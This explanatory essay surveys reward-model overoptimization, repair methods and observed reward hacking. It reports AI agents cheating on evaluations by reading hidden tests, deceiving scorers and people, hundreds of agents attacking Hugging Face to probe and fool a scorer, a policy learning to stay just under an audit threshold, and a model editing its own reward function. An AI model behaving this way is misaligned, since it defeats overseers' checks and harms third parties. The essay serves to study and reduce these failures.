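Khalaf and colleagues' artificial proxy would do well on a benchmark of randomly drawn pairs even if the 5% of responses it scores highest were terrible. About 90% of such pairs contain none of those responses, so the proxy would rank at least 90% of pairs correctly. But best-of-50 would select one of those responses about 92% of the time, because it does so whenever at least one is among the 50 it draws.

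As *n* grows, the result depends increasingly on how the proxy ranks the top responses against each other. Only 1 random pair in 400 consists of two responses from the top 5%, and only one in a million consists of two from the top 0.1%. A benchmark of a few thousand random pairs will almost certainly contain no such pair from the top 0.1%, although best-of-1,000 usually picks its winner from that group. The invented example with 99 good answers and one worthless one is an extreme case of this.

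*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, a reward model scores only what the current policy writes, while benchmarks often contain quite different outputs. A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy in training.

### Does test accuracy predict how good the policy will be?

A reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the responses it picks when selection is light. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark in which reward models must find the one correct response among four. They then had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks covering mathematics, coding and other skills. The correlation between a model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the average quality of its picks was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

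Best-of-16 applies little optimization pressure, since its KL divergence is only 1.8 nats. The reward models also varied widely in quality, which tends to raise correlations.

Accuracy was much less informative about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 different reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 across nine tests, while a comparable model that learned directly from the same kind of preference data averaged 60.3. Reward models that were well matched to the policy produced policies about as good as that comparable model, with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5. But the policy did much worse when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts or had been built from a different starting model, such as another fine-tuned version of the same Llama model. Reward models with a different starting model often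 failed to improve the policy, even if they had top benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues conclude that good benchmark accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of training.

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of different quality. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues, warns that accuracy may not match performance on reasoning tasks either, whether developers use the reward model for selection, search or training.

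Gao and colleagues found some weak evidence on the other side. In their experiment, proxies with the same test loss tended to hold up about equally well under best-of-1,000 sampling, whether they reached that loss by being larger or by training on more data. They drew their test pairs from the policy they later optimized, which may be why the test was more informative.

Training with a more accurate judge can even produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using judges that read two stories and picked the better one. Some judges answered immediately, and others reasoned first. The gold standard was a model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes. At every size, the judges that reasoned first agreed with it more often on test pairs. But in seven of eight matched comparisons,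 the policy trained with the judge that answered immediately reached a higher peak rating from the gold model. In five of these, the gap was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

The same reversal occurred within a single judge's training, where a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

Because these judges compare pairs, they can have preference cycles, so we can't attribute the whole result to errors in a fixed score. The gold model also answered immediately, so it may share preferences with the judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a different AI judge compare the policies' stories, it preferred those from policies trained with the immediate judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. I take the study as a reason to test judges by training policies with them, but not yet as evidence that reasoning makes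 a judge worse for training.

### What a gold model can't show

The riddle about holes shows that the gold model itself can be wrong. The gold model scored the pothole answer from best-of-30,000 at 0.55 and the sponge answer from best-of-10 at 0.48, even though the riddle's usual answer is a sponge.

A proxy can inherit errors like this from the gold model's labels, in which case optimization raises both scores and the result counts as an improvement. Gao and colleagues name this as their main limitation, because they measured only the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, not the one between the labels and what people want. A gold model may also make the opposite error and give a low score to something that people wouldn't mind.

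Raychev and colleagues' stories suggest that gold ratings can miss a lot. In one setting, when the policy reached its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line. The gold model had agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of test pairs, but people had written all the stories in those pairs. A reader who sees one story at a time also can't notice that the policy keeps repeating an opening.

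Researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that this size gap imitates the real situation, in which human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully. The larger model is a reasonable stand-in for that complexity, but its size doesn't make its judgments correct.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measured the accuracy of best-of-*n* on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then fell as *n* grew, so the pattern doesn't occur only with gold models.

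It is harder to know whether results from small models apply to large ones. The largest policy in Gao and colleagues' experiment had 6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter policy's. When Raychev and colleagues used a judge that reasoned before judging, the larger policy peaked earlier, at about step 130 of training for 8 billion parameters and about step 320 for 4 billion. These results don't contradict each other, because KL divergence and training steps measure different things, but with so few sizes, neither supports much extrapolation. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can.

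## Experiments that correct the score and optimize again

When a developer corrects a score, the output with the highest score usually changes. Whether the new output is better depends on the errors that remain.

Suppose a score ranks 100 ordinary answers correctly, from 1 to 100, but gives ten worthless answers scores from 101 to 110. An optimizer that maximizes the score picks the worthless answer scored 110. If the developer corrects that answer's score, the optimizer picks the worthless answer scored 109. After nine corrections, it still picks a worthless answer, even though the score passes every test built from the nine known errors. After the tenth, it picks the best ordinary answer, and the true reward rises from 0 to 100.

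Partial repairs also help when selection is lighter. Suppose each worthless answer has a 0.1% chance of turning up in any draw. Best-of-100 then returns a worthless answer 63% of the time before any corrections and 39% of the time after five. Best-of-1,000 still returns one 99% of the time after five. Testing how much a repair helps therefore requires optimizing against the repaired score as hard as the developer plans to, then judging the resulting answers.

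Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, show how a test for old errors could mislead. They built one reward model from Qwen3 and another from Llama 3.2, trained both on comparisons from the same pool, and matched them at 79.8% accuracy. They then trained small language models against each. The models trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns on 97% to 100% of test questions, compared with 17% to 30% for those trained against the Llama reward model. But the second group also left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up. A developer who tested only for invented details would think that switching from the Qwen reward model to the Llama one had solved the problem.

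### Training a policy to find the errors

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate the search for upward errors. Their method, Adv-RM, uses the reward model under attack, *R*₁, and a second reward model, *R*₂. It trains a language model to write responses that *R*₁ scores highly and *R*₂ scores very low. If *R*₁ scores a response *y* above the average for the starting policy, the language model's reward is

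*R*₁(*y*) − λ*R*₂(*y*).

Any other response earns less than this. The researchers set λ between 8 and 12, so a low score from *R*₂ matters much more than a high score from *R*₁. With equal weights, the attack's success rate in one test fell from 93% to 16%. Two reward models can both give a response a high score and differ only in how high, and such a response may be perfectly good. Without the requirement that *R*₁ score the response above average, the success rate was zero.

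The researchers attacked three reward models that were then among the best on RewardBench. Four people compared each adversarial response with an ordinary one, without knowing which method had produced it. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred the adversarial response but the people preferred the ordinary one.

| Reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary training, continued too long | An error that Adv-RM found |
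| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% | High scores despite gibberish in a long text |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% | High scores for text without punctuation |

Attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other, so a list of one reward model's errors is a poor test of another.

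To repair the reward models, Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial response with an ordinary response to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. However, they repaired reward models with 8 billion parameters, not the three large ones in the table.

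They then trained policies against the repaired reward models. These policies kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary reward model. In a test with a gold model, peak policy quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a smaller decline after the peak. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, too small a change to indicate how much longer training could run.

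Errors may remain even after the last attack fails. Adv-RM looks for responses on which *R*₁ and *R*₂ disagree, so it can miss a response that both overrate. The examples it finds also tend to be similar. When the researchers added many more than 1,000 of them, the policy got worse, perhaps because the reward model had learned too much from a few kinds of mistake. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

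### Using the reward model against itself

*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) introduces REFORM, a method that generates misjudged responses without a second reward model. REFORM writes each response one token at a time. A policy trained on human preferences proposes the most likely next tokens, and REFORM chooses the one that gives the unfinished response the lowest score, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. This should produce a good response with a low score. REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences to get bad responses with high scores, and chooses the tokens that score highest.

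REFORM applies this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly with the most confidence, because earlier work suggested that such pairs influence training the most. Whenever a new response reverses the ranking of its pair, REFORM adds the response to the data with the correct label. It then trains a new reward model on the combined data.

They tested this on two sets of safety comparisons, using the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral. They padded the responses, or repeated, misspelled or capitalized the harmful words in them. These changes lowered the accuracy of the repaired reward models less on average than that of the originals, except for capitalization. On unaltered pairs, accuracy fell after the repair from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each test had 512 pairs, so the drops amount to about three and nine pairs and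 could be due to chance.

Pathmanathan and Huang also optimized against the repaired scores, using best-of-16 and reinforcement learning that they stopped early. An AI judge found the results slightly less harmful than those obtained with the original reward models. This is encouraging, but best-of-16 is weak optimization and stopping early also guards against reward hacking, so we can't tell how well the repaired scores would work under stronger optimization.

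REFORM beat simpler search methods mainly at finding good responses that the reward model underrated. The simpler methods did about as well at finding bad responses that the reward model overrated. An optimizer usually exploits overrating, so REFORM's advantage is mainly in finding the less dangerous kind of error. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim that their reward models are robust to everything, and they say that generating every possible failure may be intractable.

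### Repairing a hand-written reward

In robotics or medicine, the proxy is often a formula that somebody wrote by hand. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the formula and adds a learned correction *g* to it:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Show a person what this policy does and what a reference policy does, and ask which is better. The reference might be a policy that imitates human drivers.
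3. Fit *g* to all the comparisons collected so far, and go back to step 1.

If the formula ranks two runs in the wrong order, *g* could correct this by raising the better run's reward or lowering the worse run's. The method favours lowering the worse run's reward, because reward hacking usually comes from rewards that are too high. It also keeps *g* close to zero where the formula's ranking already matches the person's.

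In one of the test tasks, an agent has to water tomatoes in a small grid, but when it steps on the sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered and it collects the full reward. The reference policy waters only some of the tomatoes. Both ways of changing the reward would make following the reference policy more rewarding than standing on the sprinkler. But raising the reward for everything the reference policy does would also train the agent to leave tomatoes dry.

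The other three tasks were controlling traffic, treating diabetes and setting pandemic restrictions. In all four, the repaired reward produced a better policy than the reference, and after the first round of comparisons no rival method did significantly better. The comparisons came from the simulators' true rewards, with some random noise, rather than from people.

The researchers then optimized the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair. The policies stayed as good or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but the policy in the diabetes task eventually got worse.

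The method's guarantee allows for this. Suppose step 1 produces the same policy in two consecutive rounds. The data then already include comparisons between this policy and the reference, and the repaired reward agrees with them. Because the policy maximizes the repaired reward, that reward ranks it at least as high as the reference. The true reward must therefore do the same, so there is no inversion between the policy and the reference.

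That guarantee covers only two policies, and further training can lead to a third that it doesn't cover. For the larger sets of policies in Skalse and colleagues' first theorem, ruling out inversions would require exact agreement on the whole ranking. The proof of the guarantee also assumes that the comparisons contain no mistakes, that they cover every pair of runs the two policies could produce, and that people judge a run by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. A separate theorem limits the total loss over many rounds, but it applies to a version of the method with extra exploration, which the experiments left out.

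### Averaging several reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose that each of *K* reward models has errors with variance *w*, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average then has variance

*w* × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/*K*].

With ρ = 0.5, averaging five reward models removes 40% of the variance. Averaging more models can never remove more than half, because the rest comes from mistakes they share.

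Wang and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that reward models share mistakes, especially when they start from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles of reward models mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Bukharin and colleagues summarize the earlier work as showing that ensembles slow reward hacking without preventing it.

Another option is to subtract a penalty when the reward models disagree, on the theory that disagreement suggests a bad response. Bukharin and colleagues checked this against a gold model. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 among ordinary responses, so the penalty would mostly add noise there, but it was −0.70 among the responses that Adv-RM had produced. Disagreement is therefore useful for finding serious errors, but not for judging which of two normal answers is better.

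A third version uses whichever score is lowest, so that a response has to score well on every reward model. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, this worked less well than using the Qwen score alone. AI judges preferred the trained policy's responses to the starting policy's in 61.4% of comparisons when it was trained on the lower of the Qwen and Llama scores, and in 66.6% when it was trained on the Qwen score alone. The combined score also led to long responses, averaging 728 tokens. I suspect that a long answer is an easy way to include something that each reward model scores highly, but the experiment had only two training runs of the combined score and doesn't test this.

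### Lowering scores on unfamiliar outputs

*From Curiosity to Caution* needs only one reward model. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. It predicts them less accurately on responses unlike any it has seen, so its prediction error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity. The corrected score is

*r*(*y*) − λ × (prediction error on *y*).

Smith and Winkler advised analysts to discount noisy estimates more heavily, and this does something similar by treating unfamiliar responses as the noisy ones.

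The researchers had a language model with 3 billion parameters write up to 512 answers to each problem. They trained the small network on answers to GSM8K problems and also tested it on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). Each cell shows the percentage of correct answers at the best *n*, followed by the percentage at *n* = 512.

| Problems | Original score | Corrected score | Familiarity alone |
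| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the correction removed most of the decline. On BIG-Bench Hard it removed only about half, and accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%.

The last column makes me a little less impressed with the correction as a repair. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar answer worked better than using the corrected score. The reward model was apparently so unreliable on those sets that the correction helped by outweighing its score.

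A developer also has to choose how much weight to give familiarity. On GSM8K, accuracy at *n* = 512 was 72.5% with a small weight and 81.0% with the best weight tested. However, finding the best weight requires some problems with known answers.

Familiar answers can also be wrong. If the language model often makes the same mistake, the small network will have been trained on many examples of it and won't penalize it, while a correct but unusual solution will lose points. Training a policy on the corrected score would therefore reward overrated answers that look typical. Best-of-*n* with a fixed language model doesn't test for this very well, because the language model is never trained on the corrected score.

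### Checking answers during training

The repairs described so far change the score between rounds of optimization. Wang and colleagues also tried spot checks, which they call audits, during reinforcement learning. With probability *p*, training replaced a response's proxy score with its gold score, the average of the scores from two larger reward models, and subtracted a penalty. The penalty was *F* times the amount by which the proxy score exceeded the gold score, beyond a fixed tolerance.

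For example, suppose the proxy score is 2, the gold score is 0.5 and the tolerance is 1. The proxy overrates the response by 1.5, which is 0.5 over the tolerance. If *F* is 5, a checked response gets 0.5 − 2.5 = −2. If *F* is 50, it gets 0.5 − 25 = −24.5. The average fine is the same if checks happen 20% of the time with *F* = 5 and 2% of the time with *F* = 50.

The table shows how often two AI judges, which took no part in the training, preferred the final policy's responses to the starting policy's.

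| Training with the Qwen reward model | Preferred to the starting policy |
| --- | --- |
| No checks | 66.6% |
| Random checks on 2%, *F* = 50 | 67.2% |
| Random checks on 5%, *F* = 20 | 70.8% |
| Random checks on 20%, *F* = 5 | 71.4% |
| Random checks on 5%, no fine | 68.0% |
| Targeted checks on about 5%, *F* = 20 | 73.1% |
| No checks, but a penalty for length | 60.4% |

Frequent checks with small fines worked better than rare checks with large ones. Wang and colleagues think this is partly because a single enormous fine can dominate a training update. The fines seem to matter more than the extra gold scores, since checking 5% of responses without a fine raised the result by only 1.4 points.

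The rare severe checks also show why the final judgment should come from something not used in training. Without checks, 41% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. Severe checks on 2% of responses cut this share to 20%, but the independent judges saw almost no difference.

Targeted checks selected responses that the Qwen reward model scored far higher than the Llama one did. They gave the best result, although their lead over random checks at the same planned rate could be due to chance. As the policy changed, the two reward models disagreed more often, and the share of responses checked rose to 8.2%. Slightly more responses than expected also had a disagreement just below the level that triggered a check. The excess was 3.6 percentage points compared with random checks, with a margin of error that just includes zero. If the effect is real, the policy had begun to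 learn how large a disagreement it could produce without triggering a check.

Checks during training have a clear advantage over a one-off repair because they apply to whatever the policy is writing now. They can correct the proxy only toward the gold score, though, so any errors in the gold score remain. The experiment used only one small policy and one reward model, so I expect the best rate and fine to be different elsewhere.

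### Would enough rounds produce a robust reward model?

Each of these repairs could go on for many rounds. Developers often do something similar when they collect new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs and update the reward model. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), written for the research organization FAR AI, Gleave doubts that this will be enough.

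Gleave's argument starts from the record of adversarial attacks, inputs designed to make a system fail. Nearly ten years after researchers discovered that tiny changes to an image could fool image classifiers, the best classifiers were still vulnerable. Gleave and others also trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. To Gleave's knowledge, no machine learning system for a non-trivial task had ever withstood a well-resourced attack.

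A policy trained to raise a reward model's score in effect attacks the reward model, even without being aware of it. People can correct the reward model when they notice errors, but the policy may find new ones faster than people can label them. If the policy also learns to produce outputs that mislead people, their labels will make the reward model worse.

A commenter replied that this standard is too high for the reward model. It will always have errors somewhere, but it only has to be right about the outputs that the current policy produces. People compare those outputs to make the reward model accurate on them, the policy can then improve a little, and people compare its new outputs. A penalty for moving too far from the starting policy keeps each step small. On this view, a fragile reward model just means that developers need more human feedback, and larger models seem to need less of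 it for the same result.

Gleave accepted much of this. The policy is what matters in the end, so errors in the reward model are fine if the policy never reached them during training. But Gleave thought that existing reward models weren't robust enough even close to the current policy, and that fixing them could take an enormous amount of extra feedback. If people have to label nearly every error separately, the reward model saves them no work compared with scoring the policy's outputs themselves.

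So the dispute depends largely on how many other errors disappear when developers correct one. If a reward model overrates 10,000 versions of the same false claim, one correction might fix all of them or only one. Bukharin and colleagues' results are fairly encouraging, because about 1,000 examples per round were enough to stop their attack after two rounds. But their attack searches for one kind of error, and a different attack might still have worked. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, which found that overoptimization shrinks with each round of human-feedback training, but by less each time.

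I think the commenter is right about what a reward model has to do. The tomato-watering method is a good example, since it compares only the current policy's behavior with a fixed reference. In the diabetes task, the repaired reward was good enough for the policy it had produced, until further optimization changed the policy. The commenter's plan therefore works only if feedback continues for as long as optimization does. Gleave expected this to be hardest when developers want a system to learn abilities that no human has, because that takes much more training than bringing out abilities it already has.

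They also disagreed about how much harm a temporary error does. The commenter thought that a policy that exploits its reward model will just be less useful, and that developers will notice and fix it for commercial reasons. Gleave worried that rewarding bad behaviour even for a while might build something into the policy, and that later corrections would teach the policy to hide it instead of removing it.

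Gleave suggested a way to avoid that. After people correct the reward model, the developers return the policy to a checkpoint from before it found the error and retrain it with the corrected model. They repeat this until people approve of the result, then move on. The policy they keep never earned reward for the errors people caught, and retraining tests each correction. Gleave expected this to need much more human feedback than ordinary training, and suggested using the difference to measure how much harder the reward model's fragility makes training.

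## Observations of reward hacking outside controlled experiments

Most reports of reward hacking by current AI systems come from people who were trying to measure something else, such as how well a model writes software. The evaluator is usually a test suite or a scoring program that returns pass or fail. It has no preference cycle, because a pass amounts to a score of 1 and a fail to 0, but it can still pass bad work and fail good work.

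In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) point out that people found most of the recent cases after the fact, in systems too large, expensive or secret for outsiders to retrain. These cases therefore show what strong models do, but rarely why.

### Passing without doing the task

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found in 2025 that models were cheating in its evaluations. It monitored the models' written reasoning and concluded that they cheated despite knowing that users wouldn't want them to (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025).

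Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the rates that METR measured under five versions of the instructions.

| Instruction | Rate of reward hacking |
| --- | --- |
| Original wording | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

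Rogero doesn't give the number of runs, so the differences between rows may be due to chance. But no instruction brought the rate below 70%, so it's unlikely that the cheating happened only because nobody had forbidden it.

Tests can also overrate work when nobody cheats. METR ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review.

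In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In some runs, it obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these runs.

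| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a cheating run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure may be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting numbers robust, and relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

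### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must exploit known software flaws. An agent proves its success by submitting a piece of hidden data called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

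Within hours, the agents could produce flags without solving the tasks. But they believed that the scorer would also read a record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They spent much of the next few days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to make their cheating look legitimate. The attack grew out of these efforts. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents gave other reasons for joining, such as finding solutions to particular tasks.

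The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI hadn't included any check on how agents obtained their flags, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The scorer's actual upward error was larger than the one the agents were trying to create.

### Tests that reject correct solutions

An evaluator can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a widely used benchmark of 500 software problems. For each problem, a model must fix a reported issue in a real program, and the fix counts only if it passes all the tests, which the model never sees.

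OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests looked for a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

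OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have such flaws, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 flawed problems, which means at least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed, even if the 362 unaudited problems have no flaws.

Underrating good options usually does less harm than overrating bad ones, but a test that accepts only one function name gives a model that has memorized the original fix a large advantage over one that solves the problem. OpenAI found evidence of this in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included a detail from the program's release notes that the tests required but the problem description omitted. All the frontier models that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions.

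OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. It audited SWE-bench Pro too, after the best pass rate on the public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Rogero cites a review by Cursor, a coding tool company, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

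Errors in the two directions can make each other worse. If a test rejects every honest solution, an agent can pass only by cheating, and the agents given impossible ExploitGym tasks were in that position. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern at several companies, where agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it.

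### What does the searching

Errors in a score do harm only when something finds them, whether that is the training process, a sampler that picks the highest-scoring output, or the agent itself.

Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so a model can pick up a habit of cheating without looking for errors in the score, much as OpenAI's models picked up a habit of mentioning goblins. Rogero argues that the same thing happened before the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI kept training models that had been exploiting one of its internal systems for more than two months. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so they can't confirm this.

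A sampler chooses among a model's outputs without changing the model. Suppose that 4% of a model's attempts fix a bug, and another 1% pass the tests without fixing it. If a sampler draws 100 attempts and submits one that passes, it will submit a false fix about one time in five. Drawing more attempts doesn't change that share, because the tests give every passing attempt the same score. But if the tests reject all the real fixes, the sampler can submit only false ones, and it will find at least one in 100 attempts 63% of the time. The clearest evidence about samplers comes from best-of-*n* experiments like those of Gao and colleagues, where the sampler was the only thing searching for high-scoring outputs.

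An agent can also search for exploits while it works, by trying things out and reasoning about how the scorer behaves. GPT-5.6 Sol was doing this in METR's tests, since METR was evaluating a finished model, not training it. Drawing fewer samples wouldn't have helped much, because the agent could search within a single attempt.

It is hard to tell how much of an agent's behaviour comes from earlier training. Çağatan and Zhao studied this question in small text-based worlds. In one, a shortcut crosses a hazardous area, and models took it whether or not a supervisor was present. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible reward but 13.4 on a hidden measure that included safety. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward in similar worlds, the gap widened. This shows that training can make the problem worse, but it doesn't explain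 GPT-5-mini's behaviour, because its developer's training methods are private.

### Does cheating show that a model wants reward?

Turner, who warned against building systems that aim for high grades, argues that the cheating seen so far doesn't show that training has produced such systems. People use "reward hacking" to mean two things. One is satisfying a test in an unintended way, for example by writing a program that returns the expected answers without calculating them. The other is trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake, perhaps by tampering with the program that calculates it. Turner thinks nearly all the observed cases are of the first kind.

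A model's behaviour usually fits several motives. If a model writes that it wants a higher reward, it might only mean that it wants to do well, it might be imitating what people write about AI, or it might want the reward as a means to something else. Turner would be more convinced by a model that reliably chose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model changed its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins.

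METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol provide little evidence about whether the model pursues reward, because a model could look for hidden answers either to get reward or just to finish the task.

The Hugging Face incident is a harder case for Turner. Many agents were confident that their tasks were impossible and still tried to get a passing score by deceiving or tampering with the scorer. But they had no way to complete the task without passing, so we don't know whether they would have chosen completion or a passing score. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do. But some of them thought they had already disqualified themselves and so had little to lose, which weakens this evidence.

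A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which Rogero summarizes, gives more direct and better evidence of reward-seeking than any of the incidents. The researchers fine-tuned o3 on claims about what people wanted and what the grader preferred, then tested what it did when the two conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and more so as training went on. However, following a grader's preferences is different from trying to control the reward signal, which Turner's test would also require.

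### Why the rates are hard to compare

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in 475 runs of cybersecurity tests for each of five models. The Decoder reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These are far below the 70% to 95% in METR's 2025 results, but AISI and METR used different models, tasks and instructions, so we can't conclude that cheating has become rarer. AISI found cheating in only seven more runs of GPT-5.4 than of GPT-5.6 Sol, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

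The measured rate also depends on the definition used. Using an AI classifier, Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of agents showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria that also included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

Investigators also disagree about whether models know they are cheating. In 2025, METR concluded from models' reasoning that they did. When UK AISI asked models about their actions afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since a model may write one thing while it works and another when someone questions it.

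There is no clear trend in cheating as models improve. Rogero describes two studies in which more capable models generally cheated more, though each found an exception in one company's models. In a third study he describes, more capable models cheated less.

These rates count only the cheating that investigators detected. METR warns that if future models misbehave much less visibly, they may have learned to avoid detection. METR was less worried about GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its misbehaviour was so easy to see. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report on the model before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

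### What a money pump would leave in the records

None of these incidents is a money pump, since nobody led the models through a series of swaps.

Documenting a money pump against an AI system in use would require a record of the system paying to give up an option and then paying to get it back. If a purchasing agent paid a fee to return a laptop and bought the same model again a week later, an investigator would still have to rule out a change of mind and, as with the trip to Paris, show that the agent gained nothing it valued before concluding that its preferences were cyclic. A log of passed and failed tests doesn't contain that information.
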